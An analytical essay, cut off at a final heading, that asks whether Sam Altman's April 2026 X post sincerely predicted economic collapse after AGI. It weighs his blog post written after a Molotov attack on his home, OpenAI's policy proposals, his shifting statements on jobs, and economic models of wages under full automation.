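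On this evidence, a paragraph halfway down the Times of India's story may not have corrected the impression left by the headline and opening. The story is also more like the opinion pieces than the burglary report, because readers can't compare two figures and have to infer what Altman believes from a description of two odd sentences. The mismatch between headline and article is also larger than in the experiments. Ecker and colleagues' headlines gave undue weight to something in the article, while the Times of India's headline attributes to Altman a view that the article later presents as someone else's fear. The experiments don't show whether a larger mismatch would mislead readers more or be so obvious that they would notice and correct for it, as readers of the burglary report seem to have done.

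The experiments also can't show how many people the coverage misled, and nobody has tested what readers of any of these stories believed afterwards. Ecker and colleagues' participants had the whole article in front of them, but many people who see a headline on a phone or in a social feed never open the story. Telecomlive's readers could find a correction only by following the link. The experiments don't explain the reporters' own mistakes either, since a reporter who wrote that Altman had "predicted" a collapse had usually read the original post first, with no headline above it.

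## The blog post of 10 April and OpenAI's policy paper

Sixteen days before the X post, Altman responded to an attack on his house by writing about AI's effects on society at much greater length and in his own voice. At 3:45 a.m. on Friday 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house, in San Francisco. By Altman's account in The Decoder, it bounced off and hurt no one. *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026) reported that police made an arrest the same day. According to Platformer's summary of the criminal complaint, the 20-year-old suspect then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside.

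The suspect seems to have feared human extinction rather than unemployment. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) cited a San Francisco Chronicle report that he had recently written about AI leading to the end of humanity. He had also posted 34 messages on the Discord forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Shots were fired near Altman's house two days after the attack, and police arrested two other people. Some outlets called this a second attack, but OpenAI said the gunfire had nothing to do with Altman.

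A few days before Altman was targeted, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a plan for a data centre in his district, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Fortune (2026) that he saw parallels with the upheaval of the Second Industrial Revolution. He said technology was moving fast, institutions were lagging and Altman was "kind of the face of AI".

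### What Altman wrote that day

Altman published the post on Friday afternoon with a photograph of his husband and their small child, which he hoped might dissuade the next attacker. In an introductory note, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Links Molotov Attack On Home*, he said he had written the post early that morning and hadn't been sure he would publish it.

Altman began with the power of words. The New Yorker had just published a long, critical profile of him, which he called "incendiary". Someone had told him the day before that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him. He had brushed this aside, but now, awake and angry in the middle of the night, he thought that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". NonZero Newsletter read this as suggesting that the article had helped cause the attack.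 In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the profile fair and accurate and doubted that it was connected to the first attack. He also noted that Altman soon said he regretted using the word "incendiary" and had had a tough day.

Altman then wrote that not everything about AI would go well and that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", because society is going through its largest change "in a long time, and perhaps ever". In his view, safety therefore requires both aligning models, which means making their behaviour match what people want from them, and making society as a whole resilient to new threats. He wrote that part of this response is new policy to help people through "a difficult economic transition in order to get to a much better future".

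This last clause is the most relevant to the X post, but it differs from the first line in almost every respect. In it, Altman described a transition and said what it would lead to. He called the economic part "difficult" and did not write that work would end.

Altman also thought it wrong for a few AI labs to make the most consequential decisions about the future. He blamed the feuds between AI companies on a "ring of power" dynamic, in which the ambition to be the one who controls AGI corrupts people, as the ring in Tolkien's novels corrupts whoever wants it. He proposed spreading the technology widely and keeping the democratic process stronger than any company. OpenAI, he wrote, wants to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". PC Gamer questioned why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder if the aim is to democratise the technology.

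Altman also asked people to be ready to change their minds. He wrote that some of today's beliefs about AI will turn out wrong, and that no one yet understands the effects of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), except that they will be immense. Someone who believes this might fear a collapse in the same period, but he has little basis for announcing that one "is going to" happen.

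Altman ended the post by calling much of the criticism of his industry sincere and valid. He said he believed technological progress could make the future "unbelievably good". He also asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and have fewer explosions in fewer homes, "figuratively and literally".

### Who had raised the alarm

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, agreed with much of this but found the call for calm unconvincing after the heads of the AI companies had spent a decade raising alarm. Altman's line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence dates from 2015. In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs. Newton argued that the companies shouldn't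 be surprised if the public now believed their warnings.

Newton's other complaint was about democracy. Altman wanted elected governments to decide, but OpenAI had fought them when they tried. It lobbied against California's SB 1047, which would have set safety standards for the most advanced AI, and to weaken the European Union's AI Act. During the debate over another Californian bill, SB 53, it had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of an advocate who supported the bill. More recently, it had backed an Illinois bill to protect AI companies from liability for serious harm, provided that they had not caused it recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

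Altman has a good answer to the complaint about rhetoric. A person can consistently say that a technology might kill everyone and that nobody should firebomb the people who make it. Mowshowitz, who thinks human extinction is the likely outcome, makes a sensible distinction. He thinks people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, but shouldn't call its builders murderers or say that the labs brought violence on themselves. By that standard, Altman's 2015 warning and his 2026 plea are both fine. His example is weak, though, because a magazine profile is far from incitement.

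OpenAI has a weaker reply on regulation. It could say that opposing a badly drafted bill is part of the democratic process, and Newton grants that this is partly true. But that defence doesn't work well for a bill that would limit the company's own liability.

The warnings Newton quotes are about extinction and loss of control. None is a forecast that the economy will collapse because nobody works, so they are poor support for reading that forecast into the X post. Reporters who remembered these warnings may still have taken the post for another one.

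### What OpenAI proposed on 6 April

OpenAI had already described the kind of policy Altman had in mind. Four days before the attack, it published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First* (2026), a set of proposals for governments preparing for superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) noted that superintelligence does not currently exist. Altman told the news site Axios that the paper was a starting point, not a prescription, according to The Next Web (2026).

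The best-known proposal is a public wealth fund. It addresses the problem that profits from AI go to shareholders in the companies that make or use it, while most households live mainly on wages. Particle News describes a national fund, started partly with money from AI companies, that would invest in AI-driven growth and pay the returns directly to Americans. Everyone would own a small stake in the technology, including people who had lost their jobs to it.

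The tax proposals address a related problem, the loss of payroll tax revenue when software replaces workers. American employers and workers together pay 12.4% of most wages into Social Security, the state pension system. If a company uses software to replace workers whose taxable wages total $1 million a year, the system loses about $124,000 a year, however much the company's profit rises. OpenAI therefore suggested relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on corporate income and capital gains. It also raised the possibility of a direct tax on automated labour, known as a robot tax. According to The Decoder, the higher capital gains taxes would fall on top earners.

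OpenAI also wanted trials of a 32-hour, four-day week with no loss of pay. When software does part of a job, an employer can dismiss some of the staff or let all of them work less, and a shorter week gives workers more of the gain as free time. Someone who moves from 40 hours to 32 on the same salary earns 25% more per hour, and has to produce 25% more per hour to keep output the same. Trials would show where AI makes that possible.

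OpenAI also proposed writing a response to rapid job losses into law beforehand, because legislatures are slow. Once job losses from AI passed a set threshold, unemployment benefits and wage insurance would expand automatically. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. Other proposals in the paper concern a faster build-out of the electrical grid, access to AI as a basic need on a par with literacy, and plans for containing AI systems that escape control.

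Most of these ideas assume an economy that is doing well. A wealth fund can't pay out returns on AI-driven growth unless there is growth, taxes on profits and capital gains raise little in a slump, and a four-day week doesn't help people who have no work. The automatic benefits are the exception, since they make sense only if heavy job losses are a real possibility. OpenAI's main fear in the paper was that the money would go to too few people.

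A defender of the literal reading could answer that the proposals are meant to prevent a collapse, and that the first line describes what will happen without them. This is a fair point about the paper, though whether payments to households would keep an economy going is a question for economic models. But the line on X states no such condition, and someone campaigning for a wealth fund would presumably mention that it could help.

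### Whether the paper was cover

Some readers saw the paper as a change of heart. TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* observed that people usually think AI companies want minimal regulation, but that OpenAI was arguing for government oversight now. Others saw it as lobbying. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a sarcastic Substack essay published the same day as the paper, imagined lobbyists in expensive watches passing the print-ready document around Washington clubs and leaving it on the desks of members of Congress.

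AlgeriaTech's *A 13-Page Blueprint for the Intelligence Age* sums up the more serious charge, which is similar to the one about "regulatory nihilism" that Goldman reported. Critics noted that OpenAI was preparing to go public and had reason to look responsible. A national wealth fund and a new tax system would need large majorities in Congress and are unlikely to pass soon, so OpenAI gives up almost nothing by supporting them. Binding safety rules are much easier to enact and would constrain the company immediately.

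The critics have a point about OpenAI's incentives, and the Illinois liability bill strengthens it. Still, if OpenAI had only wanted political cover, it could have left out higher taxes on its own earnings and its investors' gains. It may both sincerely expect a rough transition and prefer remedies that Congress is unlikely to adopt soon. If the critics are entirely right, the paper is weaker evidence of what Altman expects, but it isn't evidence that he secretly expects something worse.

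### Does the blog post explain the X post?

Altman never linked the two posts, and the X post does not mention the attack, the blog post or the policy paper. Among those who reported on the X post, AI Coachella Valley came closest to making the connection, but it linked the post only to the policy paper. No known report traces the X post to the blog post. The link therefore seems to be an inference that readers make from the author, the topic and the dates.

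Only sixteen days separate the blog post from the X post, and someone had just tried to burn down Altman's house, so he was probably still thinking about why people are afraid of AI. The X post can be read in two ways. Altman may have been deeply worried, as the blog post suggests, and expressed the same worry more bluntly on X. Or he may have come to see frightening narratives as dangerous and used the X post to ridicule one of them.

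The second story fits the texts somewhat better. Altman had just asked people to tone down the rhetoric, and a sincere announcement that the economy was going to collapse would have inflamed it. He could also have been echoing a widespread fear. Platformer cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which a majority of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and "no one is going to work" exaggerates that expectation. But a joke about mass unemployment isn't very soothing either, and people don't always follow their own advice on X, so the blog post's plea for calm is only weak evidence of what he was doing two weeks later.

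The blog post, in which Altman was plainly being serious about AI and the economy, sounds quite different from the X post. He wrote it in the first person, hedged ("perhaps ever"), admitted what he didn't know and proposed a remedy. The first line of the X post is in quotation marks and has no identifiable speaker, hedge or remedy.

Newton and Mowshowitz distrusted the blog post for opposite reasons. Newton remarked that Altman excels at reassuring people that he is on their side, so he may have exaggerated his worry to please anxious readers. Mowshowitz thought that "will not all go well" was easy to say because it left out the possibility of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. On his view, Altman tones down the danger in public, so someone who reads the X post literally could argue that the blog post hides a belief in economic collapse. They would then have to explain why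 Altman would conceal that belief in a long personal essay but blurt it out in a two-line post about a product.

The blog post gives the literal reading some support. It rules out the idea that Altman thinks worry about AI is simply silly, and it shows that he expected economic trouble serious enough to need new policy. He was also already known for predicting the end of work, though he presented it as a promise. Fortune (2026) attributed some of the anger at him to the gap between the economy people were living in and his suggestions that they would "barely need to work".

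None of this is as strong as "no one" or "collapse". If Altman expected a hard transition followed by prosperity, he would have written the blog post much as it stands. He might also have written it for the sake of his company while expecting ruin, so the post is weak evidence of which he expected. Its reference to a "much better future" does count against his having expected ruin.

The statement of principles that Altman signed on 26 April returns to the argument of his blog post much more clearly than the two lines he posted on X the same day. Four of its five headings are democratisation, empowerment, resilience and adaptability, all of which he had called for on 10 April. The fifth is universal prosperity, and the remark about new economic models under that heading takes up the blog post's "difficult economic transition".

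## What Altman said about jobs before and after the post

Altman has talked about AI and jobs since at least 2014. Outside April 2026, he did so mostly in interviews and on conference stages, where it is usually clear that he is giving his own opinion. These remarks are good evidence of what he believed when he wrote the two lines, especially those from the months just before and the days just after. Later remarks are weaker evidence because he said in May that he had changed his mind about part of the subject.

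### The same story in an interview

The closest parallel to the post is in Sozai's *Sam Altman’s Vision For the Future!*, a transcript of a video interview from around the release of GPT-5.5. The host said that news coverage often describes AI wiping out 50% of jobs, and asked why that narrative had taken off and what Altman thought would happen. Altman answered that gloomy stories spread more easily than cheerful ones, though some caution was reasonable. He said jobs would go away, as they had in every technological revolution. But he called it tone deaf for the head of an AI company to announce that the company would eliminate half of all jobs and become the most valuable in history.

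Altman then repeated what someone had told him the day before. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, this person could do in an hour what would have taken weeks two years earlier. They had expected that to make them much less busy, but they had never been busier and were waking up in the middle of the night to do more work.

This story is almost a longer version of the X post. It goes from the expectation that AI will leave people with little to do to someone losing sleep over GPT-5.5 in Codex. Explaining what he took from the story, Altman said in the interview that he expected the economy and jobs to change a lot and thought a debate about new economic systems was warranted, but he didn't expect "a life without meaning and without work".

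The interview makes the ironic reading considerably stronger, because Altman tells this story at about the time of the post and uses it to argue against the idea that work will end. It also suggests that the sleepless programmer was based on someone else. Since the person in the anecdote had expected to have less to do, the two lines could even belong to one speaker, who made the forecast and then found himself working nights.

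The transcript has no date, so the anecdote may have inspired the post or followed it. It also gives the host and Altman the same label, so readers have to infer from context who is talking. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week*, a summary of the interview, misidentified the speaker and reported that Altman himself was waking up at night to work. Reporters had made a similar mistake with the post, treating words Altman was repeating as his own.

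### Lost jobs and new ones

Altman's early statements about jobs are his gloomiest, and Noah Smith collected several of them in Noahpinion. In 2014 Altman warned of "a new idle class" and considered a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a remedy. In 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. Someone who believed both could have written the post's first line in earnest. But by 2024 Altman wrote that he did not fear people running out of things to do, even if those things didn't look like "real jobs" to us.

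Critics often bring up Altman's 2023 remark to The Atlantic, quoted in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take*, that jobs "are definitely going to go away, full stop". He had just complained that many people in AI pretend nobody will ever be replaced. To contradict them, he only needed some jobs to disappear, though the quote on its own sounds like the end of work. In June of that year, according to Mollman (2023) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are ‘very good at doing*, he thought AI tools were good at tasks but terrible at whole jobs, at least for the time being.

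Altman's fullest statement on jobs before the post is his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He expected "whole classes of jobs going away" to be one of the very hard parts of the transition, but he also expected the world to get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before. He thought people would then find new things to do and want, as they did after the industrial revolution. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would call modern office work fake, and hoped that the jobs of the distant future would look just as fake to us but feel important to the people doing them.

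The same year, he described the transition more harshly. He told Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, that some areas of the labour market, customer service in particular, could become "totally, totally gone", according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*.

In December 2025 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Altman at OpenAI's headquarters (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*). On jobs, Altman said he was not a "jobs doomer" and that "you just don't bet against evolutionary biology" (quoted in Hiner, *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*). Fortune's later version of the remark is "not a long-term jobs doomer". The added "long-term" matters because a person can be hopeful about jobs in the long run and still be quite worried about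 the next few years.

The appeal to biology probably refers to an argument in his essay that people are hard-wired to care about other people and what they do, and don't care much about machines. He returned to it in July 2026, saying that people always want more and judge how they are doing relative to others. If so, there is no level of wealth at which everyone stops striving.

That is a good reason to think that people will stay busy, but a weaker one for thinking that anyone will pay them. A society could be full of people competing at chess, gardening and amateur theatre while machines did all the work that earns money. Altman tends to conflate staying busy with having a job, and his remark about things that don't look like real jobs shows that he isn't promising much. If work means only what people must do for a wage, his long-run picture is not far from the first half of the first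 line, though he never predicted that people would sit idle or grow poor.

In February 2026, at a summit in India, Altman accused some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that he also expected AI to displace more workers. Apparently in the same remarks, he said the effect on jobs would begin to be "palpable" in the next few years.

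### Falling prices and falling GDP

On 11 March, six weeks before the post, Altman made the remarks that came closest that year to its first line. He was responding to the public backlash against AI at an infrastructure summit in Washington held by the investment company BlackRock. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* that Altman said capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital. Altman said that balance will change if people in many of today's jobs struggle to "outwork a GPU" (the kind of chip that AI runs on). He didn't think anyone knew what to do about it, and he expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment".

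He also described entrepreneurs in India who were trying to build companies with no staff, and predicted that more thinking might happen inside data centres than outside them by late 2028. He said that GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, might fall in a "forever deflationary world", where prices keep going down. Lichtenberg used the word "plummet" for this fall and compared Altman's remarks to a widely read Citrini Research essay about AI causing economic chaos within 18 months.

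The fall in GDP that Altman describes is nearly the opposite of a collapse, because it comes from producing more goods at lower prices. If an economy makes 100 units of goods a year and sells them for $10 each, its GDP is $1,000. If AI lets it make 150 units and the price drops to $5, GDP at current prices falls to $750, although people have 50% more to consume. Statisticians normally correct for this by valuing both years' goods at the same prices, and on that measure GDP rises by 50%. Prices can also fall because people have lost their incomes and stopped buying, as in a depression, but Altman consistently describes deflation caused by greater production.

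He held this view well before April and kept it. Asked at a town hall early in 2026 whether AI could help with economic gaps, he replied that it would be "massively deflationary" (Tangermann, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation*). In the interview around the release of GPT-5.5, he wondered what it would mean to live with declining GDP while the quality of life was "going way up". He used almost the same words on a podcast from the investment firm a16z, released on 6 December. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying that society would get "way richer" even though GDP might go down, and that people in 20 or 30 years won't believe how bad we have it now.

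The second half of the first line may play on this idea. Someone who looked only at GDP might think the economy was collapsing, and Altman would find that funny. But the post doesn't mention prices or GDP, and few of its readers would have known his views on deflation.

### From late April to December

On Wednesday, three days after the post, Altman spoke on stage with Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, at a Stripe conference (*Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison*, 2026). Collison asked which area after coding would feel the next big change. Altman answered that people would realise how much time they waste clicking between messaging apps and copying and pasting, and that they could "sit back and watch an AI do most of their drudgery". He said working this way had made him enjoy his own work more. These cheerful remarks seem hard to reconcile with reading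 the post as a sincere announcement of the end of work.

Within a week, he made his views plainer in an X post against "jobs doomerism", which LatestLY's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Elevate Not Replace Humans* reported on 3 May. According to Neowin, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, who would find new and more fulfilling work. He added that people who didn't want to work hard wouldn't have to, and could still have an amazing life. On 9 May he posted that Codex had finished tasks while he played with his child. This is a gentler picture of Codex than the sleepless programmer, and it fits his promise that hard work will be optional.

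The best-known change came on 26 May, when Altman spoke by video link with Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, at the bank's conference in Sydney. In *Sam Altman Says AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ He Once Predicted Probably Won’t Happen*, Schneid (2026) reported that Altman no longer expected the kind of "jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talk about. He had thought AI would have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". He still thought the risk had been worth raising, and said it might yet prove real.

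He explained that he had underestimated the human part of work. Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, traced this to Altman's experience with automatic replies on Slack and email. It fits what he had told Collison in April, that he exchanged short messages with a few hundred employees a day and wrote them himself. This is weak evidence about the labour market, because people may care whether a chief executive answers them in person but not who fills in a spreadsheet. In June he gave a better reason, that he had underestimated how "jagged" the models would be, meaning that they do some things very well but still fail at long, complex tasks.

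By July Altman was predicting more work. According to TechRadar's *Feeling stressed and overworked?*, he told Ti Morse, host of the podcast *Relentless*, that the promised leisure never arrives because people keep finding new things to make and want. He thought people would complain about being busy after superintelligence but secretly be happy. Tangermann objected that more work had so far meant burnout for many employees, and called the claim about happiness a slap in the face.

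Reports that Altman retreated on timing in August seem to come from an episode of David Senra's podcast released on August 23. In the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026), he says that society's "built-in inertia" and scepticism of rapid change are probably a good thing, while discussing why the public mistrusts AI. The remark implies that jobs will change more slowly than the technology, but it gives no new date.

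In the autumn he talked mainly about opportunity. In September, Axios (2026) asked him how his idea that AI favours people with ideas over people with technical skills could help ordinary users. He replied that anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". He described meeting a man who had used an OpenAI model to write a niche piece of software and sold it to 50 customers for about $500 a month each, or about $25,000 a month in total. Axios pointed out that most people are doers and don't have the time or skills to start a business. If the employees are software, such a business keeps its owner busy but creates hardly any jobs for others.

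Altman gave a similar message to an interviewer from Stanford's business school in October. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI*, quotes him conceding that AI will do "huge numbers of tasks" better, cheaper and faster than people do. He still thought a time of great change was the best time to start a career.

On the a16z podcast in December, Altman compared the coming change to the Renaissance. According to 凤凰网's Chinese translation, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he said the industrial revolution had made people richer but factory shifts had made them feel less human. He expected something more creative this time, and doubted that most people are happy when life is too comfortable. He also distrusted anyone who claims to know both when superintelligence will arrive and what will then happen to the economy.

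### Does anything match the first line?

The table sorts his main statements by the period they concern. A dash means that the remark was about the other period.

| Date | Setting | The next few years | The long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Essay on his own site | Whole classes of jobs disappear | New things to do in a much richer world |
| December 2025 | Interview with Kantrowitz | – | No jobs doom |
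| March 2026 | BlackRock summit | A painful adjustment, with labour losing power | Abundance, falling prices, perhaps lower GDP |
| Around the release of GPT-5.5 | Video interview | Some jobs go and many change | People still work hard and strive |
| By 3 May 2026 | X | – | More fulfilling work, and hard work is optional |
| 26 May 2026 | Commonwealth Bank conference | Fewer entry-level losses than he had expected | – |
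| July 2026 | *Relentless* podcast | – | People are busier than they expected to be |
| October 2026 | Stanford interview | AI takes over huge numbers of tasks | – |
| December 2026 | a16z podcast | – | Much richer, perhaps with lower GDP |

None of these statements matches the post's first line, which is about everyone's work and economic collapse after AGI. Altman's warnings concern particular jobs and the next few years. He predicts hardship during the transition, followed by growing wealth, and he is most optimistic about the period after AGI.

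The first half of the line is closer to what Altman has said elsewhere than the second, so if he partly believed the line, he believed the first half. "No one is going to work" exaggerates things he has said, including his promise that people won't have to work hard. It would have been only a slight exaggeration of what he was saying in 2014 or 2021. "The economy is going to collapse" contradicts nearly everything he has said about the economy after AGI, except that GDP might fall, which he treats as a flaw in the measure.

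### Whether he changed his mind or his message

Many commentators doubt that his public statements show what he thinks. TechRadar observed that his views often change with the situation. Gizmodo recalled a 2015 remark that his job was "to help people destroy jobs" and saw the May comments as crisis management by a man taking a company worth nearly $1 trillion public. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) also connected the comments of both Altman and the head of Anthropic to share listings.

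Public opinion may have been another motive. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Schneid that research had made Americans' negative view of AI clear, and that the industry, Altman above all, had reversed its position in response. He found it hard to tell whether they had changed their forecasts or only what they said publicly. Smith also suspected a competitive motive. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and predicted mass job losses most loudly, so OpenAI could present itself as the friendlier company. That week in May, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasted Altman's "rosier" remarks with a warning by Anthropic's Chris Olah that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale".

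Angelo (2026) reported on 17 April, in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, wanted industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric. Altman said much the same in August, faulting the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses when it could have talked about freedom and small businesses (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, 2026).

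There is less evidence for the charge that he suits his message to his audience. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* noted that he stresses new jobs more in Asia and the Pacific than in the United States. But in India in February he warned of real job displacement, and his optimistic stage talk in April and his May remarks about finding more fulfilling work were for American and worldwide audiences. The Next Web took the May remarks as a correction about the timing and shape of the disruption, and noted that he still expected most customer support jobs to disappear.

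Altman replies that his prediction failed. TechRadar quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. This is more specific than most changes of message because he named the jobs he had expected to go, so readers can check employment figures to see whether he was right to drop that forecast. In June he added that the companies using the most AI were hiring the most.

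But his two explanations have different implications for the long run. If people keep their jobs because customers and colleagues want to deal with a human, those jobs may survive even very capable AI. If they keep them because today's models are jagged, with gaps in what they can do, the jobs are safe only until the models improve, and AGI by most definitions would not have those gaps. So even if Altman sincerely changed his mind about 2026, there could still be serious trouble later.

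Both accounts may be partly true. Smith takes the cynical one seriously but still calls the shift "more evolution than revolution", because Altman had been saying for years that AI would destroy occupations and create new tasks. The dates support Smith, since Altman's optimism about the long run was in print by 2024, so neither the share listing nor the unpopularity of AI in 2026 can have produced it. Altman's revision in May concerned how fast entry-level jobs would disappear, which the post's first line doesn't address.

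Altman's public record can't disprove the cynical view that even his 2024 optimism was salesmanship and that he privately expects ruin. But as with the blog post, anyone who holds this view has to explain why he would hide that belief everywhere else and then announce it on X.

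## What economic models say about work and output after AGI

The first line of Altman's post joins two claims, that no one will work after AGI and that the economy will collapse. If everyone stopped working today, the economy would collapse, because people's work goes into nearly everything it produces. After AGI, it need not collapse, because machines could do that work. *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, ends by saying that at present "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", but that in a world with AGI nobody would miss us.

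A collapse after AGI would therefore need some cause other than a shortage of workers. The main candidate is a demand shortfall, in which people and firms buy less than the economy can produce because people who have lost their wages can't afford much. The best-known models of full automation leave this problem out, so they are a good guide to what an economy could produce after AGI, but not to how much of it people and firms would buy.

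### How wages can fall while output grows

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. As AI improves, machines can do harder tasks. If the human brain has limits, machines can eventually do every task that people can, which is full automation. The tasks complement each other, so doing a lot more of one is a poor substitute for doing enough of another.

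As long as people are scarce compared with machines, they do only the tasks that machines can't, and this scarcity keeps their wages high. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output in this phase is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

Here K is capital (computers, robots, buildings and so on), L is labour, Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and A is the general level of technology. Once Φ passes K/(K + L), there is too little purely human work left to occupy everyone. Some people then do the same tasks as machines, and the formula becomes

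Y = A(K + L)

An extra worker now adds exactly as much as an extra machine, and earns the same.

The simulations start with A = 0.5, L = 1, K = 4.6 and Φ = 0.608. These values give an output of 2.14, a wage of 1.40 and a labour share (the part of income that goes to workers) of 66%. If AI learned every task overnight, before anyone could build more machines, output would rise by 31%, to 2.8, while the wage would fall by 64%, to 0.5. The labour share would drop to 18%. If the stock of capital then grew tenfold, output would reach 23.5, the wage would still be 0.5, and the labour share would fall to about 2%.

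Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** Some tasks always remain too hard for machines. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages grow nearly as fast.
- **Full automation in 20 years:** Wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing by 18% a year.
- **Full automation in five years:** Wages collapse after about three years, and the growth boom comes earlier.
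- **A burst of automation:** AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when the economy has built enough machines to make people scarce again.

The fourth scenario shows that wages can crash without AGI. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a plain-language account of the same scenarios, explains that wages may decline when automation moves too quickly, even if it is never complete.

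Two extensions of the model change the outlook for wages. If AI also automates research, productivity (A) keeps rising and raises wages, possibly without limit. But if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, growth eventually stops and wages do badly, even when some tasks always remain for people. Even in this version, the model's most pessimistic for output, output levels off rather than collapsing.

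None of the scenarios has mass unemployment, because Korinek and Suh assume that everyone always works and that wages adjust until employers want to hire them all. Their model therefore supports neither half of Altman's first line as he worded it, but it does show how workers could do very badly while the economy grows extremely fast.

### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo's model has a similar structure, but workers fare better in it. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with enough compute (computing power, plus energy and machines for physical work). Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praised him for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes a rigorous debate possible. His definition assumes a disputed point, that there is no work only a human could ever do. For example, he assumes that a machine can make up for lacking a therapist's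 human touch by using more compute.

He then separates bottleneck work, without which growth would eventually stall, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows. Energy, food, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary, and so, he suggests, may academic economics. As compute becomes abundant, the economy automates all the bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people. If all work is a bottleneck, long-run output is

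Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the total stock of compute and H is the compute it would take to replace every worker. This has the same form as Korinek and Suh's second formula. Output grows as fast as compute does, and workers' share of income, H/(Q + H), shrinks towards zero.

A worker's wage in this economy equals the value of the compute needed to replace them. If replacing an electrician takes ten units of compute, and each unit could otherwise produce $3 worth of goods an hour, the electrician earns $30 an hour. Doubling the economy's compute doubles the machines' contribution to output but does not change that wage.

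The labour share could take a long time to approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would perform at least 8 × 10^25, about 80,000 times as many. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain uses, the world's computing capacity would have to grow by about that factor to match its population. Restrepo puts the long-run limit on compute at 10^54 operations per second, at which point people's contribution would be negligible.

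He also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce things the old way, and earn more than they did outside. In a competitive economy, someone would already have taken advantage of this, so wages can't be that low. The argument applies to workers as a group, and some of them could still lose a great deal.

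Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse and Restrepo finds that they don't, mainly because their models differ in what workers need to do their jobs. In Restrepo's basic model, workers need only their skills, so higher prices for other resources can't stop them from working as they did before. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers also need capital, and automation raises the cost of using it from about 0.16 per unit at their starting values to 0.5 after full automation. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if workers have to compete with AI for other scarce resources. Real workers need land, energy and buildings, so his result is probably too optimistic, although he expects AGI to increase the supply of some of these too.

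Whether the transition is smooth depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, total wages rise steadily and people have time to move out of automated jobs. If compute is plentiful but automation still needs better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly eliminate a type of job. Restrepo calls this second path jagged and risky, and it is closer to what people fear from AI.

### How an economy could fail to sell what it makes

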